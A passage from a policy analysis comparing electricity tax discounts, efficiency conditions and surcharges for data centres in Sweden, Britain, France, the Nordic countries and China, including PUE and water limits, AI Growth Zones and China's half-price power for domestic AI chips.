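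The auditors estimated the tax relief at 750 million kronor (€75 million) over five years, and the companies' spending on management systems and efficiency at 708 million kronor. At an electricity price of 4 cents per kWh, the reported savings were worth €58 million a year, so the companies would have recovered their money in about 15 months. Such a short payback could mean that the companies had been overlooking very profitable investments, in which case the programme was useful, or that the state was paying for investments they would have made anyway, and the evidence suggests some of both.

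It is also unclear how much the certificate contributed to the savings. Reported savings doubled between the second and fifth years, once the management systems were running, and 80% of companies said the systems had given them valuable ways to monitor energy. But electricity prices were also rising, and neither evaluation separates the two effects. France, which also requires an energy management system for its data-centre discount, cannot assume that the certificate alone will reduce consumption.

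### Targets that rely on the companies' own figures

A government that negotiates an efficiency target needs to know how cheaply a site could save energy. The company knows this best, but if it admits that savings are cheap, it gets a harder target. British industry passed its 2010 target in 2002, and data centres reached their 2020 target two years early. The government cannot tell from these results whether companies worked hard or the targets were low. Sweden's rule avoided negotiation, but companies still had a reason to withhold information, because any measure they listed became compulsory if it would pay for itself within three years. Some therefore left out measures they were unsure of.

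The latest target for British data centres came from the industry. techUK's *Data Centres Climate Change Agreement Target Periods 7* (2025) announced that the government had accepted its counterproposal, a 14.5% improvement by the end of 2030 against a 2022 baseline. That origin is a reason for suspicion, but the target may not be easy to reach. If the measure is still PUE and the average site only just met the first target, going from 1.93 to 1.65, another 14.5% would take it to 1.41. Overheads would have to fall by 37%, compared with 30% last time, and by more if the average was already well below 1.65 by 2022. Operators with half-empty halls would find the target much easier to meet.

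Governments can reduce their dependence on the companies by collecting their own data. The agreement has already helped, because every participating site had to install permanent meters for its computing equipment. Some operators had known only their building's design PUE, and techUK reports that the real figure surprised them. The first applications also gave Britain an unusually good measurement of its colocation industry's electricity use. With several years of readings from the more than 170 sites reported in techUK's *Climate Change Agreements (CCA) for Data Centres*, officials could base the next target on what the best comparable sites have achieved and adjust it for how full each building is.

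Good records also make compliance easier. Telecity, an operator with 13 British sites, had ISO 50001 certificates for all of them and had its energy data audited externally every year. Its application was the only one to reach the Environment Agency's registry without a query, although Telecity still needed far more staff time than it expected.

techUK's other main argument is that the discount keeps data centres in Britain. It points out that energy is a major cost for operators and that data travels easily, so a British tax could cause leakage. The manufacturing studies give this little support, since neither the British levy nor the German surcharge had a detectable effect on jobs. But they followed plants that already existed, and a company choosing where to build its next site has much more freedom. The argument is also weaker for colocation companies, which tend to stay in cities near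 their customers, as Pan Fang and Greenstein found in the United States. Britain's agreement thus covers the operators that are least likely to leave and excludes the cloud companies' own sites, which could move more easily.

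## Electricity tax and price discounts for data centres in France, the Nordic countries and Britain

Britain negotiates efficiency targets with its colocation industry through the Climate Change Agreements. France publishes a list of conditions, and data centres that meet them pay less tax on their electricity. Of the current discounts, France's most clearly ties cheaper electricity to meeting a standard.

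### France's lower tax for certified sites

France taxes electricity for qualifying data centres at a reduced rate, which parliament created in the budget for 2019 by adopting *Amendement n° I-2336* by Bothorel, Hennion and colleagues. Since August 2026 large business users have paid €26.35 per MWh, while qualifying data centres pay €10, according to ecologie.gouv.fr's *Guide 2026 sur la fiscalité des énergies* (2026). The lower rate covers only consumption above 1 GWh a year, but a site with an average load of 114 kW uses that much, so few commercial sites are too small to benefit.

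*French data center policies affecting sustainability* (Rahkonen, 2025) sets out the two main conditions for the discount. The site must have an energy management system certified to ISO 50001 or an equivalent standard. It must also follow a recognised set of good practices, such as the EU Code of Conduct for Data Centres, covering matters like monitoring, cooling water and waste heat. Neither condition requires a particular PUE. EU rules already oblige most operators that report to the European database to have an energy management system, so the discount partly pays them for something they must do anyway.

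For a site that draws 10 MW on average:

10 MW × 8,760 hours = 87,600 MWh a year  
(87,600 − 1,000) × (€26.35 − €10) = €1.42 million a year

*France sets strict PUE and WUE thresholds as tax incentive* (Rahkonen, 2026) puts the saving at just over €1 million because it uses an older ordinary rate of about €22. At €1.15 to the pound, the current gap of €16.35 per MWh is worth about £14, the same as the discount planned for North East England.

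A further test for the discount may exclude some AI companies. The French tax authority's website, impots.gouv.fr (2025), gives the minimum "electro-intensity" as 2.25%, which the official guide equates with 1 kWh of electricity per euro of value added (roughly, a company's revenue minus what it buys from suppliers). A colocation operator should pass easily because it earns little per kWh used in its building. But an H100 chip that rents for $2.40 an hour and needs 1.31 kW, as in the study by Newkirk and colleagues, brings in about €1.60 per kWh. After paying for the electricity, its owner has around €1.50 of value added per kWh, or only two-thirds of a kWh per euro. The owner might still qualify by holding the building and the chips in separate companies. Otherwise, the discount would go mainly to colocation and older cloud sites.

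### Limits on PUE and water from 2027

France now plans to add numerical limits based on a site's measured annual performance. The draft rules would apply from January 2027. Rahkonen expected the final text in the second quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether the government has published it.

According to a French official whom Rahkonen consulted, the final PUE limits may stay close to targets that already exist in the *Décret tertiaire*, an energy-saving decree for service-sector buildings:

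| Floor area | PUE target for 2030 in the decree | Possible limit for the tax discount |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 m² | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000–10,000 m² | 1.4 | Slightly below 1.4 |
| Up to 1,000 m² | 1.6 | Slightly below 1.6 |

These figures are demanding. The European Commission's proposed minimum standard would require existing data centres to get below 1.5 by 2030. Rahkonen expects that many French sites would have to upgrade their cooling to keep the discount.

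The draft also sets an initial WUE limit of 0.35 litres per kWh. This should be much easier to meet, as 80% of the sites that reported to the European database for 2024 were below 0.4, but having both limits stops an operator from reaching the PUE target simply by evaporating more water. French officials have indicated they may exclude recycled water and rainwater from the calculation.

The decree's penalty for missing a target is €7,500 per building, although the authorities can impose it repeatedly and publish the offender's name. Losing the tax discount would cost a 10 MW site almost 190 times that amount every year. Linking the discount to PUE would therefore give operators a much stronger financial reason to meet the existing targets.

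Suppose a large site draws 10 MW at a PUE of 1.4 and pays €80 per MWh before tax. Improving its PUE to 1.2 would save about 12,500 MWh a year, worth €1.3 million at the ordinary tax rate. If the improvement also qualified the site for the discount, it would save another €1.2 million a year. An upgrade that would take six years to pay for itself from energy savings alone would then take a little over three. A site that reached only 1.21 would not get the discount.

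Sites that reuse their waste heat would be exempt from the PUE limit but not the water limit. PUE does not account for heat that warms nearby homes, and a heat pump that makes the heat usable can add to the site's overhead energy use. The exemption could be broad, because French law already requires data centres above 1 MW to recover waste heat unless this is technically or economically infeasible. Its scope depends largely on how much heat a site must supply to count as reusing it.

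### The 55% utilisation rule

Looser PUE limits would apply to sites whose computing equipment runs, on average, at more than 55% of its maximum power. Cooling systems usually work best near full load, so an old building that is well filled may already be near the best PUE it can achieve. A busy site also makes good use of the grid capacity reserved for it. But the 55% threshold is based on how much electricity the servers use, which can rise without them doing more work.

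Most servers have power management, which reduces their consumption when their workload is low. Rahkonen examined test data for servers with 2023 processors from AMD and Intel, and counted power management as on if a server's idle consumption was below 40% of its maximum. Servers with power management on were much more likely to fall short of 55%.

To see why, take servers that work at full power 30% of the time and sit idle for the other 70%. Assume that an idle server uses 30% of its maximum power with power management and 50% without it:

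With power management: (0.30 × 100%) + (0.70 × 30%) = 51%  
Without power management: (0.30 × 100%) + (0.70 × 50%) = 65%

The operator doesn't have to switch power management off everywhere. If the site has 10 MW of servers and a PUE of 1.3 that passes only the looser limit, it is enough to do so on 30% of them:

| | Power management on all servers | Off on 30% of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation | 51% | 55.2% |
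| Electricity used in a year | 58,100 MWh | 62,900 MWh |
| Tax per MWh above 1 GWh | €26.35 | €10 |
| Yearly bill, at €80 per MWh before tax | €6.2 million | €5.7 million |

The operator would save about €500,000 a year by wasting 4,800 MWh. Switching off power management on every server would raise the bill to €6.7 million, so it would not save money. Only sites just below the threshold therefore have an incentive to waste electricity, much like the German plants that could gain an exemption by using slightly more than 10 GWh. Rahkonen understands that French officials are considering a lower threshold, but this would only create the same incentive for a different group of sites. Measuring how busy the processors are would avoid the problem, if operators could collect the data.

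The draft also lets operators define "maximum power". If a server has a power supply rated at 1,000 watts, can draw at most 600 watts with the parts installed, and averages 360 watts, its utilisation is 36% measured against the rated figure and 60% against the most it can draw. Rahkonen concludes that few if any data centres would pass if they had to use the rated figure, but a site could pass by using the manufacturer's power calculator.

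Colocation operators can meter the average power use of a customer's hall, but the maximum depends on which servers the customer has installed. Customers have been reluctant to share this information, even for the compulsory European database. Without it, a colocation operator cannot calculate its utilisation, so it would have to meet the stricter PUE limit even if its halls were as busy as those of a cloud company that owns its servers.

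### The failed attempts to cut the French rate to €3

The value of meeting France's conditions has changed sharply with emergency tax cuts during the energy crisis:

| Period | Ordinary rate for large users, per MWh | Qualifying data centres, per MWh | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 – January 2024 | €0.50 | €0.50 | None |
| February 2024 – January 2025 | €20.50 | €0.50 | €20.00 |
| February – July 2025 | €22.50 | €0.50 | €22.00 |
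| August – December 2025 | €25.79 | €0.50 | €25.29 |
| Since August 2026 | €26.35 | €10.00 | €16.35 |

For two years, an operator that let its certificate lapse would have lost no tax relief. Comparing the number of certified sites before, during and after that period would be a good way to measure how much compliance the discount produces. It would be better evidence than a count of certified sites today, because many of them may hold ISO 50001 to satisfy customers or EU rules.

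When the emergency rate ended, data centres' tax rose from €0.50 to €10, although the 2026 budget had lowered their permanent rate from €12. Several members of parliament wanted to cut it further, to €3. Fugit, Marion and colleagues (2025) proposed this in October 2025 in *Amendement n° I-CF1055*, as did Midy in *Amendement n° I-3142* and Bothorel (2025) in *Amendement n° I-1477*. All three proposals failed.

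They argued mainly on grounds of consistency and competition. Tax law classes data centres as "electro-sensitive", and other electro-sensitive businesses pay €3. Bothorel said data centres are also the only industry that must meet environmental conditions to get its reduced rate, and warned that a 1,900% tax increase would send investors a bad signal. France was hoping to secure €109 billion of AI investment that companies had announced in 2025.

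The percentage is accurate but makes the saving look larger than it is. A cut from €10 to €3 per MWh would save a 10 MW site about €600,000 a year. On Epoch AI's figures, €7 per MWh is less than 1% of the yearly cost of an American AI data centre, so it would seldom decide where a company builds, though it matters more to a colocation operator with thin margins. The argument about consistency is harder to answer, because a data-centre operator that meets extra conditions and still pays more than a factory has reason to feel unfairly treated.

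Midy (2025) made a different proposal in *Amendement n° I-3136*, which also failed. Data centres that met the environmental conditions would have paid €3, and those that did not would have paid €10 instead of the ordinary rate. The proposal, which Midy presented as an environmental incentive, would have weakened the existing one by shrinking the gap between compliant and non-compliant sites to €7, less than half the current gap. Cutting the rate to €3 for compliant sites and keeping the ordinary rate for the others would have widened the gap to over €23.

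In *Amendement n° 1482*, Bonnet, Amirshahi and colleagues (2026) proposed abolishing the discount, arguing that nobody can assume in advance that a data centre serves the public interest. Their amendment lapsed. They cite an estimate by RTE, the French grid operator, that data centres used 10 TWh in 2022. If all of that electricity received today's discount, the state would give up €164 million a year. The real cost should be well below this unless consumption has grown a lot, because some sites don't qualify and each site pays the full rate on its first gigawatt-hour.

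There is also an environmental case for attracting data centres to France, whose electricity is mostly low-carbon. The Groupe de travail numérique (2026), a working group set up at the government's initiative, reports that more than half of the electricity behind French digital services is used abroad, on grids that emit far more carbon. The French environment agency expects this share to reach two-thirds on current trends. Moving some of this computing to France would cut emissions even if the buildings were no more efficient. However, the working group's figures cover only where the electricity is used, not whether a tax discount would bring computing to France.

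### Relief and withdrawal in the Nordic countries

The Nordic governments offered larger reliefs than France and asked for less in return. Finland moved its biggest data centres to the lower industrial tax rate in 2014. Norway introduced a reduced rate in 2016, and Sweden followed in 2017. Sweden based eligibility mainly on the size of the site and cut the tax on qualifying data centres almost to zero.

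By late 2022 electricity had become scarce and expensive, and governments had begun to doubt that data centres were a good use of it. In its 2023 budget, Norway's government proposed ending the reduced rate for cryptocurrency miners. Sweden ended its relief for all data centres in July 2023. Their tax rose from 0.6 öre per kWh to 39.2 in most of the country and 29.6 in the north, an increase of roughly €25–34 per MWh. The increase adds over €2 million a year for a 10 MW site in the north, more than the entire French discount. In 2025 Finland's government also announced plans to return data centres to the ordinary rate.

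The number of new data centres before and after these changes is a poor measure of the reliefs' effect, because demand for computing was growing everywhere. Some of the best-known sites also opened before the reliefs, including Google's in Hamina, Finland, in 2011 and Facebook's in Luleå, Sweden, in 2013. Cold air and plentiful low-carbon power were therefore enough to attract at least some large operators. The reliefs may have attracted others or encouraged these two to expand.

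The Swedish tax relief lasted six and a half years, much less than the life of a building. An operator that opened in 2020 and expected ten years of low tax got about a third of that. Companies that remember this will probably value the next offer below its face value unless a contract or a law guarantees how long it will last.

### How grid congestion would pay for Britain's discount

Britain's location-based electricity discounts for data centres in AI Growth Zones are due to start in April 2027, at up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in North East England. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology intends to exempt qualifying data centres from some of the electricity system costs they would otherwise pay.

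The government expects savings on constraint costs to cover the exemption, but those savings depend on how often the lines to England are full. Suppose each MWh that a Scottish data centre uses avoids £100 in constraint payments when the lines are full and nothing when they have spare capacity. Because data centres run day and night, the lines in this example would have to be full 24% of the time for the average saving to reach £24 per MWh.

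NESO's *Growing energy demand in Scotland could help lower long term bills* (2026) supports the general reasoning. NESO operates the British electricity system, so its view carries weight, but the paper is only a forecast. No data centre has received the discount, so nobody can yet compare it with the savings.

The government promises "no additional cost for other electricity billpayers", but this holds only if the data centre would not have been built in Scotland without the discount. If a 500 MW site would have gone there anyway, it would have reduced constraint costs without a discount, and other customers would have kept the savings. At 80% load, the discount would transfer up to £84 million a year from those customers to the operator. The fairness of the scheme therefore depends on what share of data centres would locate in Scotland only because of the discount, even if the government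 measures the congestion savings perfectly.

Savings should also shrink as the grid improves. The UK government's *Reformed National Pricing Delivery Plan* provides for up to £70 billion of investment in the transmission network, which the government expects to help reduce constraint costs. The discount is supposed to match the savings, so it should fall too, and the government will review it in 2030. This makes it hard for operators to count on ten years of support. A site that opens in April 2027 would get the discount for about three years before the review, worth at most around £250 million for 500 MW in Scotland, while one that opens in 2029 would get it for about a year.

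### Who could qualify in Britain

To become an AI Growth Zone, an area must show that it can obtain at least 500 MW of power by 2030 and will have 100 acres available for construction by 2028, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Scotland's first AI growth zone*. It also needs enough water, good fibre connections, and planning permission or a credible way to get it by 2028. The government prefers sites near renewable or nuclear power. A zone that met the power requirement only at the deadline would reach its full size in 2030, the year of the review.

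These are tests of whether an area can host a very large project, so they miss some data centres that relieve congestion. A 20 MW site in Glasgow uses surplus wind power as well, per megawatt-hour, as one in the Lanarkshire zone, but would pay the full price. South Wales has a zone but no discount, because the government offers discounts only where it expects new demand to reduce system costs.

In October 2026 the government added tests for how data centres are built and run. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) encourages all data centres to meet these tests, and "strategic" data centres must meet them to qualify for additional government action. New buildings should have a design PUE of 1.3 or better and use little public water. Operators should reuse heat where a viable customer is nearby, publish their energy and water use every year, and agree a plan to invest in the local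 community. They should also favour British suppliers and help develop British AI hardware.

If the electricity discount counts as additional action, Britain would combine a reward for location with a set of standards. Its efficiency test would be weaker than the one France is planning because it uses a building's design PUE. Some operators in the British colocation agreement found that this can differ from the actual PUE. The annual reports would at least reveal such differences, and the government could make the discount depend on them.

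The covenant also expects data centres to cover any energy costs they create, so that households don't pay them. This is compatible with the discount only if the congestion savings are real. The Scottish Greens' *Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres* (2026) rejects the discount, pointing out that household energy bills are due to rise by 26% in January. The party puts the yearly electricity bill of a 500 MW data centre at about £900 million, which is £205 per MWh at full load. The £24 discount would lower this to £181, almost three times Epoch's average American price of £64. If the party's estimate is right, the discount closes only about a sixth of the price gap between Britain and the United States.

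### Progress since November 2025

Ministers have been slow to settle the details of the discount. In January 2026 Michael Shanks, an energy minister, called it a "proposed" scheme in an answer (Parallel Parliament, *Renewable Energy*, 2026). In April he told parliament that the Department for Business and Trade would consult on the options (Parallel Parliament, *Energy*, 2026). The Scottish Greens still called it a proposal in early December, less than four months before the planned start. An operator choosing a site during 2026 could not know exactly what discount it would receive.

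The zones themselves have moved faster, although many of the figures attached to them are forecasts:

| | What had happened by December 2026 | What the government forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | Five zones designated by April | £28 billion of potential investment |
| Lanarkshire | A £300 million loan for two data centres | More than 3,400 jobs |
| North East England | Ten large data centres already had planning permission | Up to £20 billion of investment |
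| Electricity discount | Nothing paid | Up to £80 million a year for a 500 MW site |

The number of zones and the £28 billion figure come from a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), and the jobs forecast comes from the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). The Lanarkshire loan is firm evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that the discount attracted private money. Telecompaper's *DataVita secures GBP 300 mln for data centres* reports that the National Wealth Fund, a state investor, guaranteed £202 million of the loan. That guarantee may have mattered more to lenders than a discount whose terms they had not seen.

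In North East England, the evidence suggests that little of the investment depends on the discount. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) describes an investigation by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, on which EuropeanPowell advised. The group found that the ten data centres had received planning permission six months before the government announced the zone, and that no others were planned. The £20 billion was an official estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and companies had not committed to it. The government announced the discount eight months after the permissions, so the discount cannot have influenced the choice of location. It could still help to get the projects built, because permission does not guarantee construction.

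The discount would be largest in Scotland, where the British government does not control planning. In July 2026 the Scottish National Party voted to freeze all new data centres, which could stall the Lanarkshire zone, Stan (2026) reports in *Scotland weighs datacentre freeze that could stall UK AI*. The party's vote is not law, but it adds a risk of delay where the government most wants operators to build. For an operator with chips waiting to be installed, delay can outweigh the discount.

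Grid connection delays are the other obstacle. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a large British AI data-centre agreement after delays reportedly pushed the site's power supply into the 2030s, according to Modern Scot's *Microsoft Quits UK Data Centre Over Grid Delays* (2026). A site connected that late would have received no discount before the 2030 review, even in a zone with the full £24 discount.

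## China's surcharges, western computing hubs and discounts for domestic chips

France and Britain make electricity cheaper for data centres that meet certain conditions. Chinese authorities do this too, but they also charge more to data centres that fail to meet conditions. They have used electricity prices to influence how efficient data centres are, where companies build them and whose chips they use, usually alongside permits, quotas or bans.

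### Beijing's surcharge on inefficient sites

In 2014 the city of Beijing banned new data centres except for very large sites with a PUE below 1.5, and it later tightened that limit to 1.4 and then 1.3, according to *Beijing steps up power and renewable energy regulations on datacenters* (Kang, Liu and Thompson, 2021). In April 2021 the city drafted a surcharge for inefficient existing sites. Those with a PUE between 1.4 and 1.8 would pay an extra 0.20 yuan per kWh, and those above 1.8 an extra 0.50 yuan. The lower rate is about $30 per MWh, almost the same as the largest British discount.

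The current version, which took effect in 2026, has a stricter limit but a much lighter charge. Under the Beijing economy bureau's *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案*, its plan for existing data centres, the limit is 1.35 and the surcharge applies only to the electricity a site uses above it:

Surcharged electricity = (actual PUE − 1.35) ÷ actual PUE × total electricity

The rate is 0.20 yuan per kWh up to a PUE of 1.7, where overheads are twice what the limit allows, and 0.50 yuan beyond that. For a site whose computers use 50 GWh a year:

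| PUE | Total electricity | Electricity above the limit | Surcharge from 2026 | Surcharge in the 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 70 GWh | 2.5 GWh | 0.5 million yuan | None |
| 1.5 | 75 GWh | 7.5 GWh | 1.5 million yuan | 15 million yuan |
| 1.7 | 85 GWh | 17.5 GWh | 3.5 million yuan | 17 million yuan |
| 2.0 | 100 GWh | 32.5 GWh | 16.3 million yuan | 50 million yuan |

Kang and colleagues' description suggests that the 2021 surcharge covered all of a site's electricity, and the last column is calculated on that basis. If so, a site with a PUE of 1.5 now owes a tenth of what it would have owed under the draft.

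Beijing's newer formula is better designed, though. It adds 0.20 yuan to the price of each wasted kilowatt-hour, so an operator gains from every improvement, even if it doesn't reach 1.35, whereas France's planned limits would not reward an operator that narrowly missed them. Beijing's formula still has one sudden jump, because a site's surcharge rises from 3.5 million yuan to 9 million when it goes from 1.70 to 1.71.

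If ordinary power costs 0.80 yuan per kWh, the surcharge increases the saving from each kWh of waste avoided by a quarter. The city also offers grants of up to 1,200 yuan for each tonne of coal equivalent that a retrofit saves. At the 2021 draft's conversion of 5,000 kWh per tonne, a retrofit that took the site in the table from 1.5 to 1.35 could earn a grant of 1.8 million yuan, slightly more than one year's surcharge. The surcharge ends once the site has stayed within the limit for three months and officials have reviewed the work. Inefficient sites also have a green-power target of 40% of their electricity by 2025, compared with 20% for sites at 1.2 or below.

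Operators may pass the surcharge on to customers. Kang and colleagues expected them to, because colocation space in Beijing was scarce and the city was approving little more of it. Passing it on has probably become harder, since average rack rents in Beijing have declined, according to JLL's *The surge in AI-driven computing demand has prompted GLP to expand* (2025).

JLL also reports that Shanghai, Zhejiang, Guangdong and Anhui have introduced local versions since 2024. Judge (2025), in *China*, notes that provinces can reward efficiency as well as penalise waste, by offering lower prices to new projects that plan to meet the targets. These discounts are therefore based on a project's design.

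It is less clear how high the central government will let cities set their surcharges. In June 2026 it allowed local authorities to merge their efficiency surcharges into one of no more than 0.10 yuan per kWh, and to use the money to reduce the costs of running the power system. Caixin's *钢铁、电解铝等行业启动节能降碳改造* (2026) lists the nine industries covered, which include steel, cement and aluminium but not data centres, so the city of Beijing can presumably keep its higher rates for now.

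### Why average PUE fell

The average PUE of China's data centres fell from 1.7 in 2016 to 1.48 in 2023, according to Caixin Global's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid* (2025), cutting energy overheads per unit of computing by almost a third. The surcharges can explain only a little of this. Most of the period had passed before Beijing drafted its surcharge, and the other provinces on JLL's list acted only after the period ended. The improvement sped up at the end, with average PUE falling from 1.54 in 2022 to 1.48 in 2023 (Ye, 2025, *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*). But 2023 was also the last year of a national programme to build more efficient sites.

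The average can also fall without any old site improving. Suppose that the industry starts with a PUE of 1.7 and then doubles in size, and the new buildings run at 1.26:

(1.70 + 1.26) ÷ 2 = 1.48

China's data-centre industry grew rapidly in these years, and Judge describes PUE limits as a condition for approving new sites in key regions. Newer cooling equipment also helped lower PUE. Liquid cooling can reduce a site's PUE from 1.5 or 1.6 to 1.2 or less, according to the summary in *How to Balance Deployment of Power-Hungry Data Centers?* (Zhao, Qin and Fan, 2025). Beijing officials drew up lists of data centres to close, clear out or rebuild, under a city government plan that also set minimum tax contributions per rack. Closing an inefficient site lowers the average PUE even if the site never paid a surcharge.

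Existing data centres in Beijing had an average PUE of 1.40 in 2025, the year before the revised surcharge began. The 2024 plan aimed to get them below 1.35 by 2027, but the city's digital economy plan for 2026–2030, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, moves the deadline to 2030. The later date suggests that officials don't expect the surcharge to work quickly.

Researchers could measure the surcharges' effect fairly well because provinces introduced them at different times. The method Tian and colleagues used to study American tax exemptions would suit this case, but nobody seems to have applied it. According to Dialogue Earth, China is to place mandatory limits on the energy use of computing facilities. Once every site faces a legal limit, it will be hard to tell which improvements came from the surcharges.

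### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Most of China's users and companies are in the east, while much of its wind and solar power is in the north and west. In 2022 the government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme to send work that can tolerate delay, such as storage, offline analysis and AI training, to data centres near that cheap power. The programme designated eight national hubs containing ten data-centre clusters.

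The name is a little misleading, because three of the hubs surround Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong–Hong Kong area. A fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing, two of the largest cities in the interior. Irene and Nick point out in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* that only the other four hubs, in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, are remote.

New data centres in the hubs must get 80% of their power from renewables, up from 50% in 2021, according to chinapolicy. Judge says data centres across the hub regions should reach the same share by 2030. Operators can comply by buying green certificates, which may not add new generation. The requirement also favours the west less clearly than it did, because the city of Beijing announced in October 2026 that new computing centres in the city must use only green power, according to National Business Daily's *《北京市“十五五”时期新型能源体系规划》印发*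 (2026).

Low electricity prices were the west's main attraction. Zhao and colleagues report rates as low as 0.26 yuan per kWh in Inner Mongolia, compared with a national industrial average of about 0.40. The state planning commission argued that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. Irene and Nick object that operating costs exclude the building and the chips, which cost an AI data centre far more than electricity does. The commission's figure is more relevant to the older storage and cloud sites that the programme originally targeted.

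Changes to the national grid tariff add very little to the gap. New charges took effect in August 2026, and data centres are among the users that gain, because they use their connections steadily. But Guo (2026), in *输配电价新政落地*, quotes an electricity retailer who puts the saving for a customer using 100 million kWh a year at several hundred thousand yuan, or less than 0.01 yuan per kWh. The same reform cut the charge for sending power between provinces in the north-west by about 15%. Some in the industry expect the cut to attract heavy users to the region, but it also makes western power cheaper to send elsewhere.

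The national government also set quotas in its 2024 plan for greener data centres, the *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*. The hub regions had to host at least 60% of new computing capacity by the end of 2025, and cities were not to plan new large data centres if existing ones had filled less than half their racks.

Local officials had their own incentive to build data centres, because the investment counts towards their province's economic growth, which helps their careers. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes provinces competing with subsidies, cheap rent and tax relief. Shaanxi, which was not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one. Xi Jinping eventually complained, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The competition has continued. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that Jiujiang,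 a city in Jiangxi province, offers subsidies for both computing and electricity and has a 2 billion yuan fund for new industries.

### How full the western sites are

Critics of the programme say that many of the resulting buildings are nearly empty. Their figures are low, but they measure different things:

| Source | Which sites | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue Hao, in chinapolicy | North-western data centres | Electricity load in the fifth year, as a share of the plan | 30% |
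| The Strategist | Some western data centres | Utilisation | 20–30% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chinese computing clusters, including those of telecom companies | Utilisation | Below 30% |
| Irene and Nick | One western AI centre | Racks filled | Below 50% |
| Irene and Nick | The same centre | Use of the servers installed | Below 30% |

Irene and Nick take their example from a Chinese state newspaper. If fewer than half of a data centre's racks hold servers, and those servers do less than 30% of the work they could, the centre is using under 15% of its potential. It still costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

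Yue's figure is the most useful for judging electricity policy, because other customers may have to pay for lines and substations built for demand that never materialised. The remaining figures do not show that the western location is the cause, since none has a comparable figure for the east, and the one from Zhao and colleagues covers clusters across the country.

Location probably does matter, however, because remote sites need long fibre links and have trouble finding staff. Irene and Nick cite a 2021 industry report in which north, east and south China had 87.5% of the country's data-centre workers. They also list the ten provinces and cities with the most chips. Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, is first, and only two, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, are western. Companies seem to have moved their computers to the outskirts of the big cities more than to the far west.

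Defenders of the programme point to the largest AI sites. Damien Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, maps the main clusters and finds the largest in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where wind and solar farms often have to switch off because nobody can use their power. The new national energy plan treats computing as a way to absorb this surplus. This argument has the same weakness as the similar one for Britain's discount in Scotland, because data centres also need power when there is no surplus. One large site in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab has its own 300 MW wind, solar and storage station, which covers only about 40% of the site's planned consumption, according to chinapolicy.

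The same site, run by Zhongjin Data, trains AI models around midday, when solar output is highest. Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Apple have put data centres in Ulanqab or in Zhangjiakou, north-west of Beijing. State television's website reports in *人工智能从“训练为主”转向“训练与推理并重”* (2026) that the eight hubs and three newer zones had more than 85% of China's AI computing capacity by July 2026. But this total includes the hubs around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, and it measures capacity, not use. Electricity consumption is better evidence of use. Internet data services consumed nearly as much electricity in the first half of 2026 as in the whole of 2024, though that figure is not broken down by region.

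Both sides can be right, because they are describing different sites. Alibaba or Tencent already has computing work to run when it opens a data centre in Ulanqab. A local government that builds first and looks for customers afterwards has to persuade companies to move their work, and a low electricity price is often not enough. Most of the utilisation figures date from 2025 or earlier, and demand has risen steeply since then, so some of the empty halls probably have customers now.

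Developers benefit from free land and low rent even if their buildings stay empty, but they benefit from a discount per kilowatt-hour only when the computers run. If officials wanted busy data centres, they would have done better to spend more of the money on electricity discounts.

### Half-price power for Chinese chips

The Financial Times reported that in November 2025 Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting the electricity bills of large data centres by up to half if they used Chinese chips. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips* reports that the discount was meant for companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which had complained to regulators about the cost of using domestic processors. Data centres with chips from Nvidia or other foreign suppliers were not eligible for the discount. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese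 provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*, some provinces also offered cash worth about a year's running costs.

The companies had complained because Chinese chips need more power. TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* puts the difference at 30–50% compared with Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Suppose a company pays 100 yuan for the electricity to do a certain job on H20s:

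Chinese chips at full price: 130–150 yuan  
Chinese chips at half price: 65–75 yuan

A discount of 23–33% would have cancelled the difference, so the full 50% makes the company's electricity bill lower than it was with Nvidia's chips.

The discount may not lower a data centre's total costs. ChinaTalk's 400 MW American site costs $4 billion for the building, $5.6 billion for hardware and $600 million for electricity over three years. If its chips needed 40% more power and the electricity price were halved, electricity would cost $420 million, a saving of $180 million. But the building would also need 40% more electrical capacity, which would add about $620 million over the three years at American construction costs and Epoch AI's factor for buildings. Construction is cheaper in China, but it would have to cost less than a third as much as in America for the discount to cover the extra capacity.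 If the Chinese hardware cost just over 3% more for the same work, that alone would cancel the saving.

The discount is therefore too small to make a company prefer Chinese chips if it could freely buy better ones, but few of the companies had that choice. China had told its technology groups in September 2025 to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, and Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) cites a Reuters report that new data centres with any state funding could not use foreign AI chips. A site under such a ban will install Chinese chips with or without the discount, so the discount compensates it for complying but has almost no effect on its choice of chip. The discount may have had more effect on which province a company chose.

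The reported price is hard to reconcile with other Chinese power prices. Tom's Hardware states that the discount brings industrial power down to about 0.40 yuan per kWh, which implies a price of 0.80 yuan before the discount. But the average Chinese industrial price is already about 0.40 yuan, and power in Ulanqab costs 0.30–0.35 yuan. Perhaps 0.40 yuan was the price before the discount. In that case, companies would save 0.20 yuan per kWh, or $30 per MWh, which is about the saving the British government promises in Scotland.

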